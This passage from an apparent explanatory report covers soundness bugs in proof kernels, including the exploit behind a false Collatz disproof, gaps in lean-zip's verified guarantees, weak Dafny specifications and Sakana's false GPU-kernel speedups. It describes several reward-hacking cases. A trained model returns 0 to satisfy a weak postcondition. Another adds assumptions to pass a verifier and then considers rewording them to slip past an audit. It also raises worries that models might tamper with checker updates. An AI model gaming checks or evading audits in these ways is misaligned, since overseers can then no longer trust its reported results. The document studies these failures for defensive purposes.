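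The second bug was in the proof kernel's own checks. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding it, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and date the fix to July 22. The bug involves free variables. In "the function that takes x to x + 1", the variable x is bound, because the function introduces it. While a proof kernel examines the body of the function, it temporarily replaces x with a free variable, which nothing in the expression introduces. A finished declaration must not contain free variables.

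Lean's proof kernel rejected free variables in definitions and theorems, but not in opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. A malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use this gap to prove False. Lean's developers pointed out that such a program already had more direct ways to insert a bad proof, so the bug did not give an attacker any new power. Comparator was not affected because its export format cannot represent free variables.

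In both cases, an attacker therefore needed to run code inside Lean. In the January case, the victim also had to use a checker that loads compiled files. Neither bug would have helped someone who could submit only an exported proof.

### Bugs that a proof alone can exploit

Other bugs persist after export. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (August 2026) list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's. Two affected people who used comparator without an additional proof kernel such as nanoda. The release notes for version 4.34.0 (September 2026) added three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. That makes eight in less than two months, though one was in Lean's module system and another in its runtime, the support code that manages memory for Lean programs.

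Stérin's failure to find a proof of False in the official proof kernel was therefore weak evidence that it had no soundness bugs. Some of the eight bugs may be newer than the experiment, but probably not all of them are.

One of Selsam's bugs involved a cache of equal expressions. The proof kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm directly that A equals C. The cache put all three in one group, and the kernel would then treat A and C as equal. That result was correct, but it depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. A specially built input used this dependence to create a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, and then to prove False. An OpenAI agent later built two different exploits. Nanoda rejected both, as expected from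 de Moura's argument. The repaired cache stores only the results of individual comparisons.

Nanoda did not help with the next bug. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must stop users from extracting data from a proof. For example, one proof that some natural number is at most 1 uses 0, and another uses 1. If users could extract the number, the equality of the two proofs would give 0 = 1. The official kernel blocks extraction from an object only after establishing that the object is a proof. When it could not simplify the object's type far enough to tell, it wrongly concluded that the object wasn't a proof and allowed the extraction instead of rejecting the input.

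Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a proof kernel written in Lean by Mario Carneiro and others, does not have the bug, even though it is less independent of the official kernel than nanoda is. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official code and probably shares some of its bugs.

The third bug was in the runtime, which counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, so an extreme enough input made it wrap around, and the official proof kernel could then use memory that the runtime had already freed. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this led to a proof of False. Proof kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. A proof kernel's trusted base can therefore be larger than its short source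 code suggests. The same release stopped supporting older versions of an external arithmetic library because their bugs could make Lean produce unsound results.

The arena's "proj-of-stuck-prop" test matches the extraction bug, and by late November no entry accepted it. This supports de Moura's point about fixes, since one discovery improved several proof kernels. However, programmers can also add new bugs, such as the guard checker's error with uniform parameters, which dates only from Coq 8.20.

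An attacker can also sometimes fool several proof kernels by exploiting a different fault in each. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could be combined in a single proof with an unrelated bug in nanoda. When bugs can be combined like this, a search only needs to find one fault in each proof kernel, which is much easier than finding a fault they all share. The calculation with three proof kernels is then too optimistic, because it assumes that bogus proofs are not designed to fool all three.

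People who work on these systems disagree about how much this matters. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a formal-methods researcher named Max and a Lean programmer named Thomas bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max expects this to happen because developers are likely to reward models for passing Lean's checks, and such training often produces cheating. Max also asks whether OpenAI's models found some of their bugs while cheating in training. Lean's release notes attribute Selsam's three bugs to adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search.

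Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot the flaws in time. An exported proof is plain text that cannot run code, so people can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with many different tools. A fake proof built to fool a proof kernel tends to behave strangely under some other test. Experts could plausibly catch a fake in a small file, but Thomas concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof would be much harder to find.

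### Proving that a proof kernel is correct

Developers can also try to prove that a proof kernel has no soundness bugs. Such a proof shows that the program accepts only what a written description of the logic permits. The consistency of the logic itself is a separate question. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so every such project must rely on at least one unproved assumption.

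*Lean4Lean*, a talk by Carneiro (2024), presents work on formalizing Lean's theory in Lean itself. Carneiro had earlier proved on paper that the logic of a previous version of Lean is consistent if standard set theory, extended with certain very large infinite sets, is consistent. The correctness proof for lean4lean is unfinished, and the main missing parts include nested inductive types, where several of the 2026 bugs occurred. Even a complete proof would assume that the description of Lean's logic is right and that the kernel checking the proof is sound. It would not cover Lean's compiler and runtime, so it would not have ruled out the bug in the reference counter.

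MetaRocq similarly describes a large part of Rocq's logic in Rocq and includes a type checker that is proved correct. The proof assumes that every computation in the logic terminates, which could not be proved in Rocq without also proving Rocq's consistency. It also assumes that the guard checker has the required properties, so it would not have ruled out the two guard-checker bugs credited to Stérin and Brossard.

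Candle's correctness proof reaches closer to the hardware, partly because its logic is much simpler. Candle is a version of HOL Light, a proof assistant that has ten basic rules of inference and derives inductive types from them instead of building them into the proof kernel. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so the guarantee extends to the machine code. The guarantee still assumes a set theory rich enough to interpret the logic, a processor and operating system that behave as modeled, and the soundness of HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. Candle cannot check a Lean proof directly because the two logics differ.

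Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a step toward combining the two approaches. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a verified proof kernel for a smaller logic could check. That kernel does not exist yet, but the translation is already useful as a test, since it caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits of the equality shortcut.

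## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The conjecture is almost a century old, and extensive computer searches have found no counterexample. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that it is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted it.

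De Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers as issue 14576. Kumar's disproof of an open conjecture could have been genuine, but a proof of False means that the proof kernel, or the logic itself, is broken. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

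### A parameter that vanished before the check

The bug was in the proof kernel's handling of nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To check this tree definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a new auxiliary type and checks the tree type and the auxiliary type together. If they pass, it restores "list of trees" in the definition.

The container in such a definition can have more than one parameter. For example, a "labeled list" could have two parameters, the type of its entries and a label. Lists labeled 3 and lists labeled 5 would have different types, but no field of the list would store the label. A parameter that appears in no field is called a phantom parameter.

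Suppose the tree definition uses "list of trees with label b". The auxiliary type has fields for the trees but none for b. The proof kernel type-checked only the auxiliary version, so it never checked b. When the kernel restored the original wording, b became part of an accepted definition, even if b was nonsense.

In the Collatz file, b was a malformed projection. A projection reads a numbered field from a record and specifies what kind of record it applies to. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the exploit so that developers can test other proof kernels on it. It describes a projection that specifies a record of kind C but is applied to one of an unrelated kind, W.

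A simplified example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose field 0 of a W is a number, and field 0 of a C is a proof that 0 = 1. Nobody can build a C, but if a proof kernel allows a projection to read a W as a C, anyone can build a W and pass off its number as a proof that 0 = 1.

The real exploit also padded two expressions until their hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints, matched, according to Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026). The matching hashes got around the proof kernel's caching so that the exploit could reach the flaw, but they did not cause the flaw.

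The resulting proof of False used no axioms, not even Lean's standard three, so the axiom report gave no warning. Lutra Security lists every release before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10.

Ordinary Lean code cannot trigger the bug because Lean's front end, the elaborator, checks every argument as it translates the code into the core language, and would have rejected b. The exploit bypassed the elaborator by using a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the proof kernel.

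### How the file passed comparator and nanoda

Comparator had blocked Hanson's disguised negative number and Hulin's free variable because its text export could not represent them. The hidden projection was an ordinary expression with the wrong type, so the export could represent it. Comparator then replayed the proof through the official proof kernel, without the front end, and the kernel skipped the same check again. Lean's release notes confirm that the bug can be exploited even when comparator is used.

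Nanoda did check b, but the copy that accepted the Collatz file was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It did not check that the record type named in a projection matched the type of the record supplied. Nanoda therefore accepted the bad expression, which the official proof kernel never inspected.

According to de Moura, neither bug alone would have fooled both programs. Nanoda would have rejected most other nonsense in b's place, and the official proof kernel would have rejected the same projection in an ordinary definition. Lutra Security says the official proof kernel also failed to check the record's name. The accounts may differ because that kernel did ignore the name in one situation, when it compared two projections. Lean 4.33.0 added a check to that comparison as a precaution.

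Two soundness bugs can be harder to combine than these were. A proof that exploits a fault in one proof kernel usually contains a step that another kernel will reject, so fooling both requires a fault in the second that makes it wrongly accept that exact step. The Collatz bug made this easy because the official kernel left one part of the definition unchecked, and an attacker could fill that part with whatever the second checker would wrongly accept.

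### Coincidence or stronger models

Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The Collatz file therefore exploited a bug that had only just become known and one that nobody had reported.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, it would have needed to discover only one of the two bugs. Breitner suggested instead that the bugs surfaced together because strong enough models had become available.

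Other discoveries that summer support Breitner's explanation. Hulin's bug was found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean released the fix on July 22, three days before Kumar published the file. Within days of Gopinathan's report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the official proof kernel. Earlier in the year, Stérin's agents, running an older model, had found no proof of False in that kernel.

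Selsam's results are weaker evidence about timing than Hulin's, because the Collatz file had given people a reason to look for bugs. Stronger models could explain why several bugs surfaced that summer, but that would not establish whether this model found the nanoda bug itself or read about it.

### What a second proof kernel is worth

The episode shows that a proof can be unsound even if two independently written proof kernels accept it. A June talk from Lean had presented disagreement between kernels as a way to expose bugs, but the week-old nanoda accepted the false proof too.

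An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the false proof. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs current. The public website for comparator now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers track new versions of nanoda daily.

Fast updates also carry a risk. A commenter on Hacker News worried that a model trying to get a proof accepted might tamper with the checker's distribution, and expected such attempts to be much more common than soundness bugs. Daily updates could then deliver a compromised version quickly, unless other safeguards caught it.

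Lean4lean had the same bug, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. Running the latest lean4lean alongside the latest official proof kernel in July would therefore have given no extra protection against this exploit. The number of proof kernels that accept a proof is a poor measure of how well the proof was checked.

Lean4lean copies the official design because its developers want to prove that design correct, and a proof about a very different program would reveal less about the official one. De Moura notes that the developers would have found the bug when they tried to finish the proof for inductive types.

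The arena's page for the exploit lists 19 entries, of which 15 reject the file. The only two that accept it are an old official release and an entry called "parse-only", which, judging by its name, reads files without checking proofs. These results show that the current programs handle the exploit, but not how many would have accepted it in July, because their developers have since been able to test against it.

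Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues against reacting to such bugs either by continuing to treat every Lean-checked result as certain or by concluding that Lean checking means little. The post gives an example of how readers could be misled even if the proof kernel had no bugs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

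### Paulson's objection to large proof kernels

Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean and Rocq build too much into their proof kernels. The Collatz bug came from nested inductive types, and several earlier Rocq bugs came from recursive functions and pattern matching. Isabelle supports all of these features but derives them from a much smaller set of rules.

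One can define trees in this way by starting with an operation that takes a set of objects and returns every node whose subtrees all belong to that set. One then proves that there is a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, and this is the set of trees. Recursive functions take more work, because someone must first prove that each function exists. Paulson compares the labor to breaking rocks, but a programming mistake in such a construction cannot make the proof kernel accept a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Bertrand Russell contrasted the "theft" of postulating what one wants with "honest toil", and Paulson applies this contrast to proof assistants.

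Paulson also objects to storing proofs as separate objects. Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that a proof assistant could do without them. ML's type system makes the rules of inference the only way to create a theorem, so the proof assistant can discard the steps of a proof. Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the original proof kernel had missed.

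De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens that last point. It reports that nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found. But Selsam was looking for bugs, so Paulson's doubt remains reasonable if the question is whether a second checker has ever saved people from a false theorem they already believed.

De Moura defends stored proofs in reply to a different suggestion, that Lean should restrict metaprogramming to prevent such exploits. Lean's front end is untrusted by design, so soundness cannot depend on it to block bad terms. An attacker could also write a compiled file directly or alter the computer's memory. The proof kernel must therefore be able to reject bad definitions on its own, in a separate process, which stored proofs make possible. This answers Paulson's second objection well, because Milner's method protects theorems only if nothing bypasses the language's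 type system.

It does not explain why nested inductive types belong in the proof kernel. De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. That is compatible with Paulson's argument, since more complicated kernel rules create more opportunities for programming mistakes.

Commenters on Hacker News suggested practical reasons for the design. Lean and Rocq evaluate recursive functions inside the proof kernel, which keeps stored proofs short and lets a proof contain a usable program. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and does almost no evaluation, so code outside it must break each calculation into logical steps. Storing all those steps could make proofs enormous. Other commenters thought the benefits were overstated and doubted that anyone extracts programs from proofs.

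Paulson's approach would have prevented the Collatz bug, because the proof kernel would have had no special treatment of nested types. Breitner's translation of Lean's inductive types into simpler ones suggests that Lean could move at least part of this work out of the kernel. But a smaller set of rules would not by itself have prevented the overflow in Lean's reference counter, which was unrelated to logic. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October the developer Arthur Adjedj was renovating the official kernel and writing simpler ones.

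### Proof kernel bugs found from August 2026 on

Selsam's first search led to six fixes, all included in Lean 4.33.0, which was released on August 10. Lean's release notes list three as fixes for soundness bugs, one as a fix for a possible soundness bug, and two as neither. One of the three soundness bugs involved the names of the auxiliary types that the proof kernel creates for nested definitions. A submitted definition could use one of these names and clash with the kernel's own construction. Another of the three was in Lean's module system.

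The third affected people who used comparator without nanoda. Propositions are in Lean's lowest universe level, and users can write the same level in several ways. The proof kernel failed to recognize some expressions that could simplify to the level of propositions. This matters because Lean applies different rules to propositions than to data.

Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* shows how an exploit can combine two of the bugs that Selsam reported later in August, one in the equality cache and the other in the extraction of data from proofs.

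The exploit relies on a shortcut in the proof kernel's equality test, which did not consult the cache of known equalities when two expressions had different hashes. The exploit uses expressions whose hashes match when the kernel checks a general definition but differ when it later checks a particular case. As a result, the kernel recognizes a certain type as a proposition in the general definition but not in the particular case, where it allows the exploit to extract a true-or-false value. Two objects holding different values count as equal proofs, so extracting their values gives true = false.

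The arena lists nanoda as rejecting this file, but according to the release notes, nanoda accepted the original proof based on the extraction bug. The two exploits may differ, or the arena may have tested a newer version of nanoda.

The August patch, Lean (2026) 4.33.1, also extended the repair of the Collatz bug. The first fix made the proof kernel check that a discarded parameter has a valid type, but a well-typed parameter can still break another rule. For example, a definition of "tree with entries of type A" may refer to itself only with that same A. After the first fix, the discarded parameter could still contain a reference to a tree with a different entry type. The proof kernel now rejects such references.

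Other changes in the patch were precautions. The proof kernel used to install the rules of each new recursor without rechecking them. It now verifies that each rule gives a result of the expected type. It also rejects whole numbers that take more than 128 megabytes to store, unless the user raises the limit.

In October, Lean 4.35.0 made independent checking much easier. As de Moura describes, one command now exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official proof kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, two new kernels (con-leche and con-ron), and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption.

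Claude models wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory makes them all true. No structure makes False true, so if the set theory is consistent and the proof is correct, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept the Collatz file or any other proof of False. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a soundness bug in that kernel could in principle undermine it.

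Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which the proof does not cover. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, and proved with the verification tool Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs share a design, as lean4lean and the official proof kernel do, but here a proof covers the shared part. Running both guards against faults in Lean's runtime, such as the reference-counter bug, because the same fault is very unlikely to be in Rust's.

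Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads. But Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long as Mathlib, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting and rechecking does not scale to projects of this size. He says Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

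## Bugs in lean-zip, a program proved correct

A program with a machine-checked proof can crash even if the proof kernel has no bugs, because the proof covers only the code and properties that its theorem mentions. One example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used C compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had Claude write it with little guidance, in about 660 sessions according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

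### What the theorem covers

Claude's translation passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x,\ell))=x$$

This holds for every compression level $\ell$ and every byte string $x$ shorter than 1 gigabyte. Claude also proved round-trip theorems for the gzip format and raw DEFLATE, the compression method that both formats use.

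In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) explains that the size limit comes from the proof, not from compression. The proof relies on "fuel", a fixed allowance of steps, and Claude picked a limit low enough for the proof to succeed. In a newer version, shown in a June talk by Lean, the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem holds for any data that fits.

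Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy a round-trip theorem without compressing anything, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that lean-zip can exchange files with other programs. De Moura relies on the test suite for that. The theorem also covers decompression only of data that lean-zip itself compressed. It doesn't restrict how lean-zip handles damaged or malicious files from elsewhere, which are the most dangerous inputs to a decompressor.

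The library also unpacks ZIP archives, which can bundle many files together. The module that does this has no theorems at all.

### The fuzzing test of April 2026

Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip with fuzzers, which feed random or malformed input to other software and watch for crashes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) describes removing the theorems, documentation and optional links to the C library before giving the code to a Claude agent. An agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early.

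Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six attack surfaces: extracting ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives, decompressing gzip and raw DEFLATE data, and compressing data. Claude also built versions of the program that detect memory errors and wrote 48 test files by hand, modeled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. After 105,823,818 executions, the fuzzers had found four crashing inputs and one memory vulnerability.

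One of the two bugs that Gopinathan describes was in the ZIP module. The header of a ZIP archive gives the compressed size of each file inside. Lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the archive itself, so a tiny archive with an enormous file size in its header could crash the program, causing a denial of service. The standard unzip program checks the number first. No proof had failed, because nobody had stated a theorem about this code.

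The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an array, the runtime added a few bytes for bookkeeping to the requested size. Sizes have 64 bits, so a request close to the maximum made the sum wrap around to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block of memory, and the program could write far past its end. In the round-trip theorem, an array is a mathematical sequence of bytes, which has no memory to overrun. The theorem assumes that the runtime implements such sequences correctly, so the runtime is part of the trusted base.

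In lean-zip, the same unchecked number from the archive could trigger both bugs. A size check in the ZIP module would have stopped this number from causing the overflow, but other Lean programs would have remained vulnerable because the fault affected every version of Lean up to then.

Lean's developers fixed the runtime on April 14, according to the release notes for version 4.29.1 (2026), and released Lean 4.28.1 with the same fix that day. An oversized request now causes an out-of-memory error instead of corrupting memory. The error still stops the program, so the ZIP module needs its own fix.

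### Whether the proved program had a bug

Georg Weissenbacher (2026) objected that both problems were in unverified code. The Hacker News commenter ctmnt found the title of Gopinathan's post odd for the same reason. Gopinathan replied that the whole compiled program is a fair target, because a user whose money is stolen through an overflow won't care which layer the overflow was in.

The critics are right that neither bug contradicts the theorem, which remains valid after both repairs. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip itself. By comparison, recent security fixes for zlib, the C original, include two for memory overflows.

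However, the proof may have contributed little to that clean result. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs even without proofs, and Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system. The reported results also concern crashes and memory errors, so they are weak evidence about whether decompression returns the right data. Fuzzing an unproved Lean translation would help show what the proof added.

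Gopinathan is right that the publicity promised too much. De Moura's slides for a March 2026 talk described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." At the time, the theorem had a 1-gigabyte limit and did not cover files from other compressors. People who install a library also run its archive code and its runtime, and they can't tell from such a description which parts have proofs.

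Another gap, noted by the social media user t0yv0 (2026), is that the proof covers the Lean translation, while the software in use still runs the C library. Replacing the C code would extend the guarantee to more users, but could break programs that depend on its speed or on behavior the theorem does not describe.

### Programs that satisfy weak specifications

De Moura argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed set of tests, but that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. A proof prevents gaming only if the specification captures the task. Otherwise, a model can prove a useless program correct without exploiting any fault in the checker.

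Much of the evidence comes from Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. A Dafny function can have preconditions, which restrict its inputs, and postconditions, which its output must satisfy. The verifier turns the code and these conditions into proof obligations and accepts the program if it can prove them all (*Re:Form*, 2025).

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 means every program verified. Programs that compiled but did not verify earned partial credit.

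Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out tasks that the training software had logged. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a postcondition that required only a nonnegative answer. The model returned 0 every time, and Dafny correctly accepted the program. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

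Only the cowbell program is a false accept. The farm program gives the right area, but the model earned its reward without learning to solve the problem. Dafny lets authors mark such a function as "ghost", so that specifications can use it but the running program cannot.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the reward came from weak specifications. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the English problem, and how much of the solution they revealed. Only 1,149 passed. A new training run on these tasks reached a reward of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, and the new set drew on more sources, so the drop from 0.581 does not measure the earlier cheating.

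A larger model, which could make up to four attempts and read the verifier's error messages, verified 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% at the end. The thesis's abstract gives the starting point as 9.7%, but that is the smaller model's final score.

The tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which reports success rates of 82.2% for Dafny, 44.2% for Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 26.8% for Lean. Tan's filtering suggests that some of the Dafny successes were on tasks with weak or very easy specifications, though it does not show how many.

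### How to test the strength of a specification

Specifications written by experts can also be too weak. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, cite IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

Silva and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general test. They call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for some valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input.

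Their tool shows that a specification is strong by writing a small method that calls the program twice on the same input and having Dafny prove that the two outputs are equal. Dafny checks a call using only the called method's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification alone determines the output. The tool also tries to prove a contradiction at the end of the method, to catch preconditions that no input satisfies, which would make the proof vacuous.

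To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program, or replaces its body with a default answer, and keeps the versions that still verify. It then looks for an input for which the original and a changed version return different results. One program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only a nonnegative result. If the only rung is at height 463 and the longest allowed step is 1, the original returns 462, but a version that always returns 0 also verifies.

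Anyone can recheck either kind of evidence by running Dafny, without trusting the tool that found it. The tool automatically settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and Silva and colleagues supplied evidence for the rest. In all, 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak. This is not an error rate, because a language model was asked to write both a strong and a weak specification for each problem in one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench.

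Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labeled strong were weak. The model that wrote them therefore usually failed to produce a strong specification when asked for one, at least among the programs that verified. The share would probably be lower if the dataset included programs that failed verification, since a weak specification is easier to satisfy. Human labels were much more accurate. In the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, 20 of 218 labels were wrong by this test, and 19 of those were weak specifications labeled strong.

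This test does not measure whether a specification is right. A postcondition that the number of new rungs must be 0 would count as strong, though it is wrong. Some good specifications also count as weak. Lean-zip's round-trip theorem rightly allows many different compressed outputs, because a compressor may encode the same data in several ways.

*SpecRL* (2026) applies a related idea in training, rewarding a model for writing Dafny specifications that reject the wrong outputs in a set of negative tests. A postcondition that accepts any nonnegative number would do badly on such tests. Negative tests can expose a weak specification, but unlike the proof that two outputs must agree, they cannot show that the specification rejects wrong outputs outside the test set.

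### Changed conditions and added assumptions

A model that can edit the whole file can weaken a good specification. It might drop a postcondition or add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. It can also leave the specification unchanged and make the verifier assume the claims that were supposed to be proved.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with an audit that overrides the verifier. The audit extracts the specification from each submission, compares it with the original, and searches for newly added assumptions and other ways to skip a proof. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one between 2 and 3. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. If the model assumed part of the proof, the score is at most −2, which is worse than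 submitting nothing.

During training, the 35-billion-parameter model's audit failures fell to near zero on DafnyBench, a set of human-written Dafny programs, and to 0.4% of submissions when it wrote code for SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real changes to Python projects. The share of programs that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench programs and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof.

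The 0.4% includes only the cheating that the audit detected. Comparing specifications catches any change to their content, but the search for assumptions depends on a list of forbidden constructs, and a model could learn to use one the list omits. In one training episode, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and added an assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. After the audit penalized it, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

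The audit also takes the original specification as given, so it would not have caught the program that returned 0 for the cowbell problem. SWE-Proof's proofs are further limited because they concern a separate model of each Python project's behavior, much as lean-zip's theorem concerns a translation of the C library. Ma and colleagues therefore also had the agent repair the project itself, and graded the repair with tests the agent could not see. In the training run that produced the best repairs, the pass rate peaked at 88.1% for proofs but at only 72.5% for repairs.

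## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and its false speedups

Few programs have proofs, so most software is tested by running it in a harness. On February 20, 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels and uses a harness to pick the fastest. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors. Two days later, Sakana apologized because a reader had found that one of the most impressive speedups was false.

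### How the system searched

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. In the first, a language model rewrites PyTorch code as a plain function with every parameter explicit. In the second, a model translates that function into a GPU kernel. If the kernel does not compile or gives wrong output, another model summarizes the error and the translating model tries again. Together, the models translated 229 of KernelBench's 250 tasks.

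The third stage is an evolutionary search for speed. Several language models write candidates in batches of four for ten generations. Each prompt includes up to five earlier candidates that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the model can continue the trend. Some prompts instruct the model to combine ideas from different candidates.

In the last stage, the system retrieves GPU kernels for similar tasks from an archive of earlier solutions and adds them to the prompt. With these examples, it translated six of 15 tasks that had previously failed. Each GPU kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

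The search could produce real improvements. On ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, the first translation ran 1.04 times as fast as PyTorch. The network repeatedly adds two arrays and then replaces the negative numbers in the result with zeros. The system merged these two steps, which reduces memory traffic. This and further changes raised the speed to 1.44 times PyTorch's.

It could also spread false accepts, as *NOVA* describes, because an incorrect candidate that passed and seemed very fast went to the end of the sorted list as the best example to build on.

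### What Sakana claimed

Lange and colleagues reported success on 186 of the 250 tasks, counting a task as a success if the GPU kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The median speedup was 1.52 on the successful tasks and 1.34 on all 250. The system succeeded on 149 tasks when compared with code that PyTorch's compiler had optimized.

Sakana's publicity emphasized much larger speedups, of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. In a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 401*, Sakana wrote that the technology could accelerate both the training and the running of large AI models. But the system had worked only on the computations for running a model, not on the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the model's weights.

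Sakana also released 30,615 candidates and described more than 17,000 of them as verified. That count is probably about 1,000 too high, because two labels seem to be swapped in the figures for the 50 hardest tasks. Lange and colleagues list 3,271 correct candidates and 2,249 incorrect ones for those tasks, but the errors they list add up to 3,271. They also suggested using the collection to train other models, which would have taught those models to imitate any candidates that were wrongly accepted.

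### A correct answer left in memory

The X user main_horse tested a GPU kernel that Sakana had reported as 150 times faster than PyTorch and found that it ran about three times slower. The kernel passed the correctness check only when the reference implementation ran first.

The fault depends on how PyTorch manages memory on the graphics processor. Requesting new memory is slow, so PyTorch keeps blocks that a program has finished with and reuses them. A common function, `torch.empty`, reserves space for an array without clearing it, which is normally safe because a correct program overwrites every entry. The fault occurs in five steps.

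1. The harness runs the reference, which writes the correct answer into a block of memory.
2. PyTorch frees the block once nothing needs that copy of the answer, but the numbers stay there.
3. The candidate asks for an empty array of the same size, and PyTorch hands it the same block.
4. The candidate writes little or nothing, so it finishes very quickly.
5. The harness compares the block with the correct answer and finds a match.

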